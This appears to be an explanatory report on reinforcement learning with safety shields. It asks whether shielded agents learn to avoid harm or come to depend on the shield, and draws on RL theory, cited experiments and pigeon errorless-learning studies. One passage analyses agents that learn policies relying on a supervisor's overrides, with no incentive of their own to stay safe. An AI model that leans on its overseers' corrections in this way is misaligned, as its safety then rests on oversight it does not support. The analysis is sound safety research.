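# Preventing every mistake in training: do AI systems learn to avoid harm, or come to depend on the protection?

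## What it means to prevent every mistake, and how robustness is tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. If the agent steers a robot or a car, its mistakes during training can do damage. Engineers can prevent this with a shield, a mechanism outside the agent that stops or replaces actions that would break a safety rule. A violation is any action or outcome that breaks the rule, such as a collision. With a perfect shield, the agent never experiences a violation in training, and it is not obvious what such an agent has learned.

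In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in a flat, walled world with round obstacles whose positions changed at random from run to run. In one version, a filter checked the robot's every velocity command and altered any that would have taken it towards a wall or obstacle too fast. Over 1,000 random test worlds, the robot trained this way reached its goal 98.8% of the time with the filter on and 38.7% of the time with it off. Another robot, trained for just as long with no filter and free to crash, reached the goal 51.4% of the time.

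The 98.8% figure measures the robot and the filter together, so it doesn't show what the robot itself had learned. An agent has internalised safe behaviour if it still avoids violations when the shield is switched off; otherwise, it was dependent on the shield. The first two figures suggest dependence, but the third makes this less clear, since even a robot that had hit walls during training failed nearly half the time.

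Designers have practical reasons to want to remove the shield after training. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, timed one such shield, a filter that keeps a team of robots from colliding. With twenty robots, each round of corrections took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between control steps, and the filter needed every robot's position and proposed move. A shield may also depend on sensor readings that are too noisy outside the laboratory, or forbid some safe actions.

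### States, actions, rewards and values

At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. The state is the drone's cell, the actions are the four compass directions, and wind may push the drone into a cell it did not choose. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, now usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

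The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Many algorithms estimate these values and revise the estimates after each step. If the drone flies north into a building and loses a point, the estimate for "north" in that cell goes down. The estimates for moves that lead to that cell can then go down too, because they depend on the estimates for the moves that follow.

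An agent cannot learn the value of an action it has never tried, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not look best. A common rule is to pick an action at random on a small fraction of steps. When an agent without a shield collides with something while exploring, the collision does harm but also gives the agent information.

### How a shield is built

The standard form of the shield comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which adapted an earlier method for policing ordinary control software. The builder supplies a safety rule in a formal language and a model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. The model can be coarse because it only has to cover what matters for safety, not details such as where the drone is taking its parcel.

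The computation models the situation as a game between the agent and its surroundings, and works backwards from the states that break the rule. It marks those states, then marks every state from which the surroundings could force the agent into a marked state, whatever the agent does. It repeats this second step until there are no new states to mark. The remaining states are safe, and the shield permits an action only if every possible response from the surroundings keeps the agent in a safe state.

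One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at one to two litres a second when the valve is open, and out at up to one litre a second. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because full inflow with no outflow would add six litres before the valve could be closed. A rule that reacted only once the tank was overflowing would act too late.

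Where chance plays a part, absolute safety may be out of reach, and the builder sets a tolerable risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of landing in each, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky.

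Actual shields prevent every mistake only under certain conditions. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. A shield that uses a risk threshold can also let risk add up over repeated choices. Könighofer and colleagues' review describes a choice that carries a 10% chance of disaster and comes up four times in a row. A shield with a 10% limit can permit it each time, because the agent could still behave perfectly afterwards. An agent that takes the gamble all four times runs a total risk of about 34%.

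### Offering safe actions, or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues placed the shield either before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices, which is now usually called action masking. A shield placed after the agent lets safe proposals through and replaces unsafe ones. This report calls the second kind a safety filter when the replacement is as close as possible to the proposed action.

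The filter in Yang and colleagues' robot world limits how fast the robot can approach the nearest wall or obstacle. The distance to it, h, must never shrink faster than αh, where α is a fixed positive number, so the robot may approach quickly from afar but only slowly when close. If the robot's proposed velocity meets this condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest velocity that does. Alshiekh and colleagues' original version, for agents with a short list of actions, could substitute any safe action, or the agent's next safe choice if the agent ranked its actions.

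What the agent experiences depends on where the shield acts. A mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never takes them and gathers no data on them. If a filter instead corrects actions after the agent proposes them, the agent can repeatedly propose driving into the same wall and pass it safely each time.

### Blocking and penalising

A more direct way to make an agent careful is to penalise it for each violation by taking away reward. But the agent has to commit the violation, often many times, before it learns to value the action less, and even then nothing rules the action out. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block, with a penalty for each crash. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

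When an agent is penalized for a mistake, it updates its own estimates, which it keeps wherever it goes. Blocking the mistake changes what happens in the world but leaves the knowledge of what is dangerous in the shield. Blocking can even mean that the penalties are never applied in practice. The reward in Gadipudi and colleagues' experiments deducts 30 points for hitting an obstacle or another robot and 10 for hitting a wall, but with the filter in place, no robot ever lost points this way.

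A designer can block an unsafe action and also penalize the agent for proposing it. This is called an informed shield, whereas a plain block gives the agent no signal about the action it stopped. Alshiekh and colleagues considered both and concluded that the shield must stay on after training either way. With a plain block, unsafe proposals aren't penalized, so the agent's best policy may well include them. With a penalty, there is still no guarantee that the final policy has dropped every unsafe action. They based this conclusion on the design, not on a test. Their experiments compared learning with and without a shield, but did not switch the shield off afterwards.

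### Four tests that are easy to confuse

Violations during training are the easiest thing to count. Pranger and Könighofer counted them on a grid where an agent could slip into lava. The shielded agent seldom fell in, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training, even after it had learned to collect a reasonable reward. This is good evidence about the shield but little evidence about the agent, because an agent that acted at random behind a perfect shield would also have no violations.

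If a system will always have its shield, the right measure is how many violations it commits after training with the shield still on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in use for robots in a competitive game, and the robots learn tactics that avoid needless corrections. A low violation count cannot distinguish an agent that rarely needs correcting from one that needs it at every step, unless the experimenters also count the corrections.

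Only a test with the shield off can show whether an agent has learned to avoid harm on its own. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, treat safety during learning and safety after it as separate questions, and propose applying the shield less and less often instead of removing it all at once. If the agent is still learning while the shield is phased out, it may begin to commit violations, and some of its later caution may come from those violations rather than from the shielded training.

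A shield-off test should also report whether the agent does its job, because a robot can avoid collisions by standing still. When Gadipudi and colleagues ran a rival method with three robots and four obstacles, one version collided in only 4.7% of episodes but reached none of its goals.

Another test is to change the conditions, with more obstacles, a slippery floor or a bigger team. An agent can pass the shield-off test on familiar ground and fail this one. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three robots behind a filter, using a method that learns only from the corrected actions. With the filter off, the three robots collided in 8% of episodes. When the same policy controlled sixteen robots, also without a filter, they collided in every episode. Some of that rise is expected because three robots form 3 pairs that might collide and sixteen form 120. But most collisions could be avoided even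 with sixteen robots, since policies that had also learned to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions had collisions in only 2 to 13% of episodes. Anyone who had tested only the larger team would have wrongly concluded that the first policy had learned no avoidance, which the result with three robots contradicts.

### Why the shield-off test needs a baseline

If an agent performs poorly with the shield off, the shield may have kept it from learning, or the task may be hard, the training too short, or the reward badly designed. To separate these explanations, experimenters need a baseline agent trained on the same task without a shield, so that it commits violations and is penalized for them.

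When Yang and colleagues switched off the filter, the robot's performance fell by 60 percentage points. It then performed only about 13 points worse than the robot that had trained without a filter. The second comparison is the relevant one for judging whether shielded training taught less than ordinary training.

The baseline needs to be fair, though. The reward in that experiment gave up to 20 points for each step of progress towards the goal and deducted 1 for a collision, which may be why the unfiltered robot did so little to avoid collisions. Another unfiltered robot received a graded penalty whenever it proposed to approach an obstacle too fast, and it reached the goal 91.9% of the time. The deficit relative to that robot is 53 percentage points.

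Gadipudi and colleagues report a more severe failure, with collisions in 98.3% of episodes after the filter was removed from a standard learning algorithm. Their comparison has no agent trained without the filter, so it cannot show how much of the failure is due to training with the filter. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) included unshielded agents in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, where they tested whether an agent can safely learn a safe policy in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of their experiments, the shielded agents were less safe than the unshielded ones.

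Even a carefully designed unshielded baseline differs from the shielded agent in what it experiences as well as in its penalties. When a crash ends the episode, as it did for Alshiekh and colleagues' car, the unshielded agent sees less of the road beyond the first dangerous corner.

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied errorless learning, or teaching that allows few or no mistakes, by comparing it with teaching that allows them. Their learners have ranged from Herbert Terrace's pigeons to patients with amnesia. These studies are relevant here because they examine what a learner retains when it has rarely or never got the answer wrong. The analogy may fail because a pigeon can peck the wrong key at any time and comes to leave it alone, whereas an AI agent behind a shield either cannot take the forbidden action or proposes it freely and sees no harm follow.

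## What theory says about actions a learner never takes

For the standard learning algorithms, simple arithmetic shows what an agent behind a shield has learned about a forbidden action and what it may do once the shield is removed. Both depend on whether the agent scores its actions directly or estimates their values, and on what the algorithm records when the shield intervenes.

### Why a masked action gets no learning signal

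Many agents choose by score. The policy network gives every action a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^(score of a) / Σ e^(score of b),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. A higher score makes an action more likely, but every action keeps some probability. Policy gradient methods train the network by nudging these scores. After the agent takes an action, each score moves by an amount proportional to the return multiplied by a gradient, which is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. For the softmax, the gradient is 1 − π(a) for the chosen action a and −π(b) for every other action b.

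Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example in which an agent chooses once among four actions and receives a reward of +1 whichever it takes. All four scores start at 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. If the agent takes the first action, the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. The first score rises and the other three fall, although the agent has not tried those actions.

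Now suppose a mask covers the third action. The usual method replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The third action's probability drops to almost zero, and the other three rise to 0.33 each. If the agent again takes the first action, the gradient is [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33].

The zero follows from the chain rule. Write l₃ for the network's own score for the third action and m₃ for the number that enters the softmax. The gradient for l₃ is

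∂ log π(a) / ∂l₃ = ∂ log π(a) / ∂m₃ × ∂m₃ / ∂l₃.

With the mask on, m₃ is a constant, so changing l₃ does not change it. The last factor is therefore zero, and so is the product. This holds for every reward and any number of repetitions in that state.

Huang and Ontañón wrote about games, where a mask removes moves that the rules do not allow, but the same algebra applies to harmful actions. They used it to show that masking gives the correct gradient for improving the combined system of agent and mask. Their proof does not cover the network's scores without the mask.

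The result is different under what Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, where the program samples an action from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. The gradient is then [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] again, and the forbidden action's score falls even though the agent never took it. The score falls because the reward was positive, not because the action is harmful, and a reward of −1 would have raised it by the same amount. Many algorithms also subtract the average return before each update, in which case the changes to the forbidden action's score cancel out on average.

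An unshielded baseline agent gets a training signal from the harmful actions it takes. Suppose it has three equally likely actions, one of which is harmful and brings a return of −10. When the agent takes the harmful action, the gradient is [−0.33, −0.33, 0.67]. Multiplying by −10 gives [3.3, 3.3, −6.7], so the update lowers the harmful action's score and raises the scores of the two safe ones.

### What the agent does when the mask comes off

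Suppose an agent has three actions, each with a score of 0, and a mask blocks the third, which is harmful. The entries of a softmax gradient add up to zero, and the mask makes the third entry zero, so the second score falls by as much as the first rises. If training moves the two safe scores to +2 and −2, the agent takes the better action with probability e² / (e² + e⁻²), or about 98%, while the mask is on.

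With the mask off, the third score counts again, and it is still 0. The probability of the harmful action is

1 / (e² + e⁻² + 1) ≈ 0.117,

or about 12%. The agent is now about seven times as likely to take the harmful action as the harmless but unrewarding second one, because training lowered the second score and left the third alone. Over ten such decisions, the chance of at least one harmful choice is 1 − (1 − 0.117)¹⁰, or about 71%.

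The risk shrinks as training pushes the first score higher:

| Safe scores after training | Harmful choice, per decision | At least one in 10 decisions | At least one in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 11.7% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| +4 and −4 | 1.8% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| +6 and −6 | 0.25% | 2.4% | 92% |
| +8 and −8 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 28% |

In every row, the agent has learned equally little about the harmful action. It chooses that action less often only because its preference for another action has grown stronger. Masked training does little to push the agent far down the table. At scores of +4 and −4, the agent already picks the better safe action 99.97% of the time with the mask on, so the gradient is almost zero. Many algorithms also add a bonus for keeping choices somewhat random, which stops the scores from spreading further.

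The starting score also matters. If the network had started the harmful action's score at 3 instead of 0, the choices, rewards and updates in masked training would have been the same, but the agent would take the harmful action 73% of the time with the mask off. Nobody could detect this difference by measuring the agent's behaviour under the mask.

Testers often remove the randomness by having the agent always take its top-scoring action. In the original example that is the first action, at +2, so a test with the shield off would record no violations. If the same agent sampled from its probabilities, as it did in training, it would probably cause harm within ten decisions. The test shows only that the harmful action does not have the top score in the states tested. In states the agent seldom visited in training, all the scores may still be close to their initial values, and small random differences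 in those values can decide which action scores highest.

### Agents that learn values

Other agents estimate the value of each action, Q(s, a), and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Having these agents always take that action can expose the problem instead of hiding it.

A hypothetical delivery drone has to fly around a building. It loses a point for each move, and the detour has a true value of −10. Flying straight into the wall would have a value of −100, but a mask blocks that move. All the estimates start at 0. After training, the drone has correctly learned −10 for the detour, while the estimate for the blocked move is still 0. When the mask is removed, the drone flies into the wall at the first opportunity because 0 is higher than −10.

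If the designer had instead given a reward for delivery and no penalty for moves, the detour might be worth +10. The drone would avoid the wall, though it would have learned nothing more about walls. Designers sometimes set the starting estimates high on purpose so that the agent tries everything at least once. This would make every blocked action look attractive. A starting estimate of −1,000 would keep the drone away from the wall, but that knowledge would come from the designer rather than from training.

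The untouched estimate can also distort others. Q-learning, a common method for learning values, revises Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state s′. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a masked version that takes the maximum over safe actions only. With a move cost of 1 and γ = 0.9, a move that brings the drone up to the building then gets a target of −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. If the maximum included the blocked move, the target would be −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. The approach to the building would look much better than it is, and the drone could never discover the error because the mask stops it from trying the move. The masked version keeps the estimates for safe actions accurate, but it does not correct the estimate for the blocked one.

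If the shield replaces actions after the agent proposes them, the result depends on what the algorithm records. Krasowski and colleagues list the options. Suppose the drone proposes to fly into the wall and the shield sends it on the detour instead. If the algorithm credits the outcome to the proposed action, the estimate for flying into the wall moves to −10 and ties with the detour. If it credits the outcome to the detour, which the drone actually took, the estimate for the wall stays at 0. The wall doesn't rank below the detour in either case. Ranking it lower requires a penalty for the proposal itself, which an informed shield adds.

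### Why a filter can leave unsafe proposals in place

Robots usually choose actions from a continuous range, such as any speed up to some maximum. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse how a safety filter affects learning in such cases in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They call the central problem action aliasing, in which the filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action.

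Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall to 1 metre per second. Proposals of 2, 5 and 10 metres per second all become 1, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. An accurate estimate of value is therefore the same for all proposed speeds above 1. Many algorithms for continuous actions improve the policy by following the slope of the estimated value. Here that slope is zero, so these algorithms don't move a robot that proposes 5 metres per second towards proposing 1.

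Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated four-rotor drone that had to balance. They fixed one state, trained a network to estimate the value of each action there, and then updated the policy 50 times. Without a filter, the policy moved to the best action, which was safe. With the filter, the policy's proposals never entered the safe range, and even after the filter corrected them, they did not match the best safe action.

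Some designers build the filter into the policy as its final layer, so that the training calculation passes through it. The problem then moves to that layer, where small changes to an unsafe proposal in the direction the filter corrects do not change the output, so the slope in that direction is again zero. Markgraf and colleagues note that when the filter is outside the policy, errors in the value estimate can accidentally help by creating a slope where there should be none. A more dependable remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which gives the agent a slope back towards the safe range.

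Removing a filter can therefore be worse than removing a mask. A mask leaves the forbidden action's score at its initial value. With a filter that doesn't penalize unsafe proposals, the agent may have come to propose an unsafe action regularly, and the robot will carry it out as soon as the filter is off.

### Algorithms that ignore an override and algorithms that adapt to it

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) works out when an algorithm can learn as if the shield were not there. It starts from the usual description of a task, with its states, actions, rewards and transitions, and adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a mask, a filter, a human supervisor who takes the controls, or a damaged motor. Without an override, it equals the policy's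 own probability for a.

In an ordinary task, the main goals that learning algorithms pursue all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that these goals can lead to different policies when the learner's actions can be overridden. An example is a car on a cliff road with a supervisor who steers it back whenever it heads for the edge.

Evolution strategies and similar methods try out many policies and keep the ones that earn the most total reward. They judge each policy with the supervisor present, so a policy that cuts corners towards the edge may score very well if being steered back doesn't reduce its reward. These methods find the best policy for the car and supervisor together, and that policy can depend completely on the supervisor.

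Q-learning works differently, provided that it records the action that was carried out and not the one that the agent proposed. It aims at values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over all actions. The override does not appear anywhere in this equation. The value of steering over the edge is the value of actually going over the edge. So the solution is the same as for the task with no supervisor, and a policy based on it would stay on the road by itself.

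A third method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action, which can be chosen in two ways. If the algorithm draws it from the agent's own policy, Sarsa ignores the override, as Q-learning does. If the algorithm uses the action actually taken after the supervisor stepped in, the values account for future overrides but not the current one. Driving up to the edge can then look harmless, because the supervisor will act when the car gets there. Langlois and Everitt show that this second version sometimes has no stable solution.

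Q-learning therefore seems well suited to training with a shield and then removing it, but the proof that it reaches the right values assumes that the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. Ordinary Q-learning has the same condition, and designers usually rely on random exploration to meet it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this may not work with an override, because only actions that are carried out count. If the supervisor corrects the car every time it proposes to drive over the edge, the car never carries out that action, however often it proposes it.

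A strict shield makes the condition impossible to meet. The equation's solution still correctly gives the harmful action a very low value, but the agent cannot collect the data it needs to learn that value, so its estimate stays where it started. If the algorithm also takes its maximum over all actions, as the equation requires, the untested estimate spreads to earlier states, as it did for the drone.

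A supervisor who misses one dangerous move in a hundred would satisfy the condition, given enough time. Q-learning could then learn how bad the edge is from the times the car went over it. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action cannot have both the guarantee and a perfect safety record.

If the algorithm records the proposed action rather than the one carried out, the supervisor becomes part of the car's surroundings, like a guard rail. Q-learning then adapts to the supervisor and has no incentive to avoid the edge.

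### States the agent has never seen

The agent also lacks information about the states its shield keeps it out of. If a car's shield always keeps it at least two metres from a barrier, the car gathers no data on how to steer away when the barrier is half a metre away. Once the shield is removed, one mistake could put the car that close.

The closest theory comes from imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small copying errors can build on one another, so that the bound on the program's total loss grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

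J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here J(π) is the program's total cost, J(π*) is the expert's, T is the number of steps, and ε is the probability that the program makes a mistake in a state the expert would visit. Each step costs at most 1.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, since the program makes about Tε mistakes over T steps. The other comes from the steps that follow a mistake, of which there can be nearly T. A good expert rarely gets into trouble, so the training data contain few examples of getting out of it. After a first mistake, the program may therefore face unfamiliar situations and go wrong at every remaining step. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost, whereas isolated errors that cost 1 unit each would total only 0.1. The bound describes the worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that on some tasks the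 cost does grow this way.

They saw a similar pattern in two video games. In a racing game set on a track that floats in space, a program learned to steer by copying a human's laps. Training on more laps did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to recover from a bad position. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The program that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, where it had never seen the expert.

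Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, which they called DAgger. The program plays the game itself, the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and the program then trains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the racing program no longer fell off the track. In theory, a program with error rate ε in the states it visits itself has a cost of at most

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

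where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

This result may not carry over fully to shields, because a reinforcement learning agent explores and so sees a wider range of states than a program that watches a skilled driver. How many states it misses depends on the shield's margin. A shield that steps in only at the last safe moment lets the agent get into difficult positions and practise getting out of them, while a very cautious shield does not. The result also depends on u, which may be small for a bad position that the agent can still escape, and there practice helps. For the final step over a cliff, u is as large as it can be, because no expert could undo the mistake. The racing program could learn from its falls because the game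 put it back on the track each time.

Training on near-failure states seems to matter in practice too. Gadipudi and colleagues' robots coped much better with a larger team if they had also trained on artificial near-collisions.

More recent theory is less pessimistic about copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reanalysed the simplest method, in which the program just learns to predict the expert's actions. They assumed that it trains with the logarithmic loss, a standard measure that heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the expert actually did. Earlier proofs bounded the error at each step and then multiplied by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead bounded how far the program's behaviour departs from the expert's over a whole run. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, the extra cost is then at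 most of the order of

R log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward possible in a run, |Π| is the number of policies the program could learn, and n is the number of demonstrations. If the total reward has a fixed limit, the length of the task drops out. If every step can bring a reward of up to 1, R grows with the length, and the cost grows in proportion to it and not to its square. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copying worse.

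The result assumes that the program uses the same policy at every step and can represent the expert's policy exactly. A shielded system can easily break the second assumption. If a filter uses every robot's position, as Gadipudi and colleagues' did, and a single robot cannot observe all of them, no setting of that robot's network will reproduce what the filter did, however many demonstrations it gets. Foster and colleagues also accept that copying is often unstable in practice, and think the theory's usual assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

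### Generalisation and prior knowledge

The calculations for masked and blocked actions treat each state separately. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so what it learns in one place changes its scores elsewhere. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse this for scores of the form

score of a in s = φ(s) · w_a,

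where φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action. If training in state s adds c·φ(s) to the weights, the score of the same action in another state s* changes by c·φ(s*)·φ(s). The more alike the two descriptions are, the more of the change carries over.

This can make a masked action more dangerous than the earlier example suggested. For example, a car may earn reward for driving forward on open road, while a mask forbids it from doing so at the edge of a cliff. The mask blocks all learning about "forward" at the edge, but training on open road still raises the action's score at the edge. If this raised the harmful action's score from 0 to +2 in the three-action example, the probability of choosing it with the mask off would rise from 12% to about 50%.

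Generalisation can also help safety. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents without a mask in Craftax, a game with 43 actions, one of which is to go down a staircase. This action is useless except at a staircase, and the agents learned to avoid it nearly everywhere. Within 50 million frames, the probability that they took it at a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01%. This was bad for their play because they needed the stairs. But if the action had been harmful at staircases, the agents would have learned to avoid it where they had hardly ever tried it. An agent that commits a few minor violations might likewise learn to avoid serious ones it never commits.

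We can't tell from the algebra which effect is stronger in a large network. Zabounidis and colleagues' proof assumes that the descriptions φ(s) stay fixed, but real networks learn them during training, and a mask gives the network no direct signal for distinguishing states where an action is allowed from states where it is not. Still, Huang and Ontañón's agents, which were trained with a mask, did part of their task without it, so they were not acting at random.

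The calculations also assume that the agent has learned nothing about harm before shielded training. A network that has already trained on human examples, or in a simulator where it was free to crash, may start with a low score for the harmful action. If that score is −6 and the safe scores again reach +2 and −2, the probability of a harmful choice without the mask is about 0.03%, compared with 12% for a starting score of 0. The zero gradient leaves the low score in place, just as it would a score of 0, although changes to shared weights could still raise it. An agent that can predict the results of its actions using a model of its surroundings may not need to try a harmful action to learn to avoid it. For agents like these, a good result in a shield-off test could reflect caution from before shielded training, so experimenters also need to test the agent before that training begins.

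## Experiments on animals trained with and without errors

Early theories of how animals learn to tell two signals apart held that mistakes were essential. An animal learned to respond to one signal because food followed, and learned not to respond to the other by responding repeatedly and getting nothing. On this view, an animal that never made a mistake would be much like a masked agent, whose score for the forbidden action stays where it started. The American psychologist Herbert Terrace tested the idea on pigeons in *Discrimination Learning with and without "Errors"* (1963).

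### How Terrace trained pigeons without errors

Each pigeon worked in a box with a small key on the wall, which a lamp could light from behind in different colours. Pecking the key sometimes brought food when it was red, but never when it was green. Psychologists call the rewarded stimulus S+ and the unrewarded one S−, and they count every peck at S− as an error. The two colours appeared one at a time on the same key, so the bird only had to peck during red and wait during green, rather than choose between them.

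Terrace varied when green first appeared. Some birds saw it early, in their first session, soon after they had started pecking at red, while others saw it late, after many sessions with red alone. He also varied how it appeared. For some birds, green was as bright as red and lasted as long from the start. For the rest, he used stimulus fading, which means starting with an S− that is easy to tell from S+ and gradually making the two more alike.

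Pigeons seldom peck at a dark key, so Terrace began the fading by turning the key dark for a few seconds between periods of red. He then added a faint green light and gradually made it brighter and left it on for longer. By the end, green matched red in brightness and duration, so the bird could tell when to peck only by the colour.

Birds pecked at green fewer than ten times each when it was introduced early and gradually, but thousands of times when it was introduced late and at full strength. The groups that had only an early or only a gradual introduction fell in between. Late introduction caused errors because the birds already had a strong habit of pecking at the key, and the habit carried over when the colour changed.

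The experiment showed that an animal can learn to respond to one signal and not another with almost no mistakes. Damron (1974) recounts in *An Experimental Study of By-products of Successive Discrimination Learning in the Pigeon* that birds that had learned with errors often flapped their wings or turned away from the key when S− came on, while birds that had learned without errors did not. Only the birds trained with errors, which had made thousands of unrewarded pecks, had occasional bursts of pecking at green long after they had learned to leave it alone.

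Fading works by extending the bird's existing tendency not to peck at a dark key. In the terms used earlier for agents that choose by score, pecking at a dark key starts with a low score. Each step towards bright green makes the key only slightly different from the one the bird has just been leaving alone, so the low score carries over. An untrained network has no such low score for a mask to build on.

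### From colours to lines

In another 1963 study, *Errorless Transfer of a Discrimination Across Two Continua*, Terrace took birds that already distinguished red from green and taught them a harder task, in which a vertical line was S+ and a horizontal line was S−. He first laid the vertical line over the red light and the horizontal line over the green one, so the birds could still rely on colour. He then gradually dimmed the colours until only the lines were left, and the birds switched to the lines without errors.

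When Terrace instead switched abruptly from colours to lines, the birds pecked at the horizontal line many times. They also made errors when he showed the lines and colours together for a while and then removed the colours all at once. The birds had evidently kept using the colours and learned little about the lines.

The colour task could not have taught any bird which line to peck, whether or not it had made errors with green, so the abrupt switch does not show a failure of errorless training in particular. A more worrying result came when Terrace brought the colours back. Birds that had made errors with the lines now also pecked at green, which they had avoided while training continued unchanged. A run of mistakes on a different task was enough to weaken that avoidance.

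Fading and phasing out a shield both remove help gradually. Fading changes what the learner perceives but leaves it free to act, while phasing out a shield changes how often the learner's unsafe actions take effect.

### Whether the birds had learned anything about S−

A bird may leave green alone because green means nothing to it, just as a pigeon ignores the wall of its box. Or green may be inhibitory, meaning that it actively suppresses pecking. The bird behaves the same way in both cases until something else gives it a reason to peck. For an agent, the corresponding difference is between a harmful action whose score is still 0 and one whose score training has pushed well below 0.

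Psychologists test whether S−, the unrewarded colour, has become inhibitory by showing the bird a range of colours, some close to S− and some further away. If S− inhibits pecking, the bird should peck least at S− and more at colours further from it, so a graph of pecks against colour dips at S−. If S− is neutral, the graph should be flat around it. In *Discrimination Learning and Inhibition* (1966), Terrace reported a dip for birds that had learned with errors and a flat line for birds that had learned without them. He concluded that S− becomes inhibitory only if the animal has responded to it and gone unrewarded.

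Karpicke and Hearst (1975), in *Inhibitory Control and Errorless Discrimination Learning*, gave a simpler explanation for the flat line, which had looked like strong evidence that a learner needs to make mistakes to learn what to avoid. Terrace had run his test in extinction, meaning that no peck at any colour earned food. His errorless birds hardly pecked at all under these conditions, so their counts had little room to fall further at S−. This limit, called a floor effect, could have hidden a dip. Suppose a bird would normally peck 30 times a minute at a distant colour and 10 times at S−. If the test made it so reluctant that it stopped pecking altogether, both counts would be zero and the dip would vanish, even though S− still had an effect.

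Karpicke and Hearst trained pigeons with Terrace's fading procedure, using a white key as S+ and a red or green one as S−. In the test, they occasionally gave food for pecks at each colour, which kept the birds pecking. Most of the errorless birds pecked least at S−. Terrace had given them unpublished details of his experiments, including how he decided which birds counted as errorless, and had commented on a draft. The two laboratories therefore probably didn't disagree just because one had copied the other's training badly.

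In further work with pigeons, the results again depended on the method of testing. Experimenters trained birds to peck at a green key and not at a line, then showed them lines at various tilts. When pecks at the test lines earned food, the birds were slowest to start pecking at tilts near the old S−. When pecks earned nothing, the birds again pecked almost equally at every tilt. Birds trained only with food for pecking at green, with no S−, pecked more at every tilt. This comparison shows that the birds trained with an S− had learned to hold back from the lines, and were not just slow to peck at anything new.

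Together, these results overturn Terrace's conclusion about inhibition. Karpicke and Hearst proposed that a stimulus becomes inhibitory because it predicts the absence of food. A bird can learn this without pecking, by seeing that no food arrives when green comes on and that food arrives again when red comes on. Fading exposed the bird to this pattern just as training with errors did.

A shielded agent can sometimes learn in a similar way. If it can see a cliff ahead, and its shielded runs near the cliff earn less than its runs elsewhere, it may learn to keep away from that part of the road. But it learns only about places, not about actions. If the road beside the cliff were the quickest way to the goal, the agent would go there often.

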